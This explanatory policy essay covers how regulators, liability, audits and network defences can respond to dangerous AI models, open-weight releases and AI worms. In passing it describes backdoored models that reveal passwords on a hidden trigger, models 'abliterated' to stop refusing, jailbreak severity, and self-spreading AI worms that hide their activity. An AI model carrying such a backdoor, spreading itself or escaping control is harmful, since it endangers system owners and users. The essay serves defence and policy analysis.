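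Users lost Fable 5 for 19 days and did not know at first how long the suspension would last. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, advises companies not to rely on a single model for critical work. The loss was probably modest, because the model had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to an older one. A suspension would have been far worse for the hospital group, which had used its assistant for years. Regulators can therefore withdraw a model with the least disruption just after launch, when they also know least about how it behaves.

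The European Union now has a power designed for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it, if it considers this necessary. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power depends on whether the provider has met its duties and how risky the model is, whereas the US order depended on who the users were.

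The provider of a hosted model can comply by blocking European customers, but an open-weight developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) pointed to the Act's limitations for open-weight models before the Commission gained this power.

Regulators also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would consider how much the method adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale could prevent some hasty withdrawals, though the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

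### Liability and audits

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, because it must compensate victims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to software sold from December 2026, and it requires victims to prove that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. Liability works well for the hospital group's faulty assistant because the patients, the wrong doses and the company that sold the product are all easy to identify.

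But the threat of paying compensation deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, its expected bill is only $100 million a year, so it has a financial reason to spend about a tenth as much on prevention as the danger warrants. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but few insurers could cover the full amount. Liability also requires someone to sue. A victim of an AI worm might never discover who released it, and the developer could argue that whoever released it was to blame.

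An auditor can look for faults before they harm anyone. In September 2026, the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The Associated Press reported that the pledge includes an outside auditor. Such an auditor needs access to records and tests. Someone must also be able to act on a bad report, and this is where a voluntary pledge is weak.

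The open-weight model that somebody installs may also differ from the one an auditor examined. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers altered an Alibaba model so that it behaved normally until its input contained a trigger, then revealed a project's passwords. In another, changing about 0.02% of the numbers that make up a model created a lasting hidden fault. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, before testing how the model behaves. This check protects honest users from tampering, but it doesn't stop someone from altering a model on purpose and using it.

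### How long does a limit on hosted models last?

Refusals, monitoring and tiered access lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by about 4 months. UK AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking tasks. Both estimates fall within the Singapore document's range of 3 to 12 months.

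Mythos Preview provides a rough check. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had reached the ability Mythos showed in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months later, around the beginning of September. Other commentators put the date earlier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. The length of the gap depends on which ability one measures, so a single number of months is a rough guide at best.

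Four months may or may not be enough to repair the flaws that a new model can find. Suppose every machine has such a flaw and, once a repair is available, half of the owners who haven't installed it do so each month. The table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives.

| When the repair becomes available | Open model arrives after four months | Open model arrives after seven months |
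|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6% | Under 1% |
| After two months | 25% | 3% |
| After three months | 50% | 6% |

By the earlier estimate, if owners took 10 days to remove each copy, the Toronto worm would keep spreading only while more than about one machine in six was vulnerable. At this rate of patching, the vulnerable share falls to one in six after about 2.6 months. Developers would have to issue the repair within about six weeks if the gap were four months, or within four and a half months if it were seven. A worm that spread twice as fast could survive with half as many vulnerable machines, so developers would have less than two weeks to issue the repair in the four-month case. These figures are illustrative and cover a single flaw, but they show why a few extra months could make a large difference.

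A developer can lengthen the interval by using the model privately before announcing it. Keeping the model from the public might also slow competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mentions accusations that Chinese laboratories took US research through "distillation", training one model on another's answers. If competitors rely heavily on distillation, the four-month estimate would be too short for a model that hardly anyone can use.

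### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes planning around these intervals, which she calls adaptation buffers. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she doesn't think governments must therefore keep such models from the public indefinitely.

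Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced AI at any given time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous computing power, so governments can find the few organisations capable of it. The first model with a particular ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few factories, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil to extract the uranium from.

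The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments could more or less enforce controls on nuclear weapons, though the controls were extremely costly, because the weapons need a scarce material such as uranium. It argues that AI has no equivalent that stays scarce.

Toner would use the time between the first private model and widely available ones to prepare for attacks that are foreseeable by then. Governments could help power companies improve their security, developers could build the new abilities into defensive software, and hospitals could stock protective equipment. She would also lengthen this period by delaying open releases for a limited time and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly called for adaptation to accompany restrictions on what AI systems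 can do.

The most serious objection is that four months is very short. Microsoft could repair Windows in that time, but nobody could develop and test a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples. She accepts that the buffer may be too short, and warns that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, much as the Toronto team's harness did.

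The first open-weight model to match a hosted one may need a rack of expensive processors. A second, longer interval passes before a model of the same ability fits on a single machine. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a high-end gaming chip. This interval matters more for an AI worm, which has to run on whatever hardware it can capture, than for a criminal who can rent a server.

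Toner limits her proposal to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escaped human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Should developers publish the weights?

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best US models at a much lower price. Officials in Washington considered restrictions, and more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging them not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Some signatories also have a commercial interest. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

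Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto worm project, argued in WIRED in August 2026 that open models are necessary for defence. This is consistent with his team's conclusion that no provider could have stopped a worm that ran its own model. Attackers already have the models behind such a worm, so keeping those models from defenders would help nobody. Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models also shows that defenders can need a model that nobody else can switch off.

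This is a good argument about models that are already public, but a much weaker reason to publish the next one, which attackers may not be able to get otherwise. Publishing it gives them the ability at once, while defenders still have to repair millions of machines. Attackers also get a version without safeguards almost as quickly. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests.

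Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to sign the letter but denied wanting a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Quartz (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or hosted. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he opposes a US ban on using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This argument goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells hosted models and would gain if open ones disappeared.

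Testing would restrict open models only if developers had to withhold the weights after a bad result. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for agreed standards on when openness is justified and when developers should hold back. The United States and the EU could impose such standards on companies that want to sell there, but a Chinese developer willing to give up those customers could still publish its weights online. CEPA concludes that restrictions would at best delay determined hackers. By Toner's reasoning, a delay would still be worthwhile if defenders used the time.

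After GLM-5.3's release, Lambert at first saw little sign of new harm, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He became less sure after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". He also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Lambert now expects an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse. Attackers don't publish their successes, and a couple of months is too short to settle the matter.

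### Defences that work whoever made the copy

Patching a flaw protects a computer equally well against a criminal, an escaped agent or an AI worm that tries to use it. Defenders don't need to know which model is attacking, who published it or what its goal is. Hardening, or making likely targets more difficult to attack, is therefore the only one of these tools that still works after a dangerous model has spread.

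Patching alone will do less against AI worms than it did against Code Red. Papernot explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that such a worm can also exploit mistakes in how people set up their machines, such as using one password for several services. It can attack a corner café's old laptop, which no human hacker would have bothered with, and use it to reach something more valuable. Guan and colleagues recommend that owners use AI to find their own weaknesses before a worm does. They say owners also need faster ways to check that a repair is safe, since finding flaws sooner helps little if the repairs then wait to be checked.

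Separating parts of a network can stop an outbreak even if some flaws remain. Suppose each machine can contact only three others, unlike in the Toronto test, and one machine in four is weak. Each copy of the AI can then reach an average of 0.75 weak machines, so its reproduction number stays below one however clever or fast it is, even if nobody removes it. But people need connections to do their jobs. A server that installs updates on every machine, or one administrator's password that opens all of them, would reconnect the separated parts.

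Defenders can detect a worm that carries its own model by looking for large file transfers. Sending the model slowly could make the transfer harder to notice, but at 1 megabit per second a 100-gigabyte model takes over nine days, nearly as long as companies typically take to find an intruder. Detection is harder when most copies carry only a small agent program, as in Toronto. Those copies were still detectable because they contacted one another through unusual channels and tried the same passwords on many machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could have the worm hide this activity.

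Some machines can't be protected in any of these ways. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, mostly cheap Android television boxes. If a fifth of all devices can never be repaired, at least that share will remain vulnerable however long the adaptation buffer lasts. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), Anthropic advises making systems harder for AI worms to enter, but also preparing for a world in which the worms "are here to stay". Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another. People have little reason to replace a television box that still plays films, even if attackers are using it against others.
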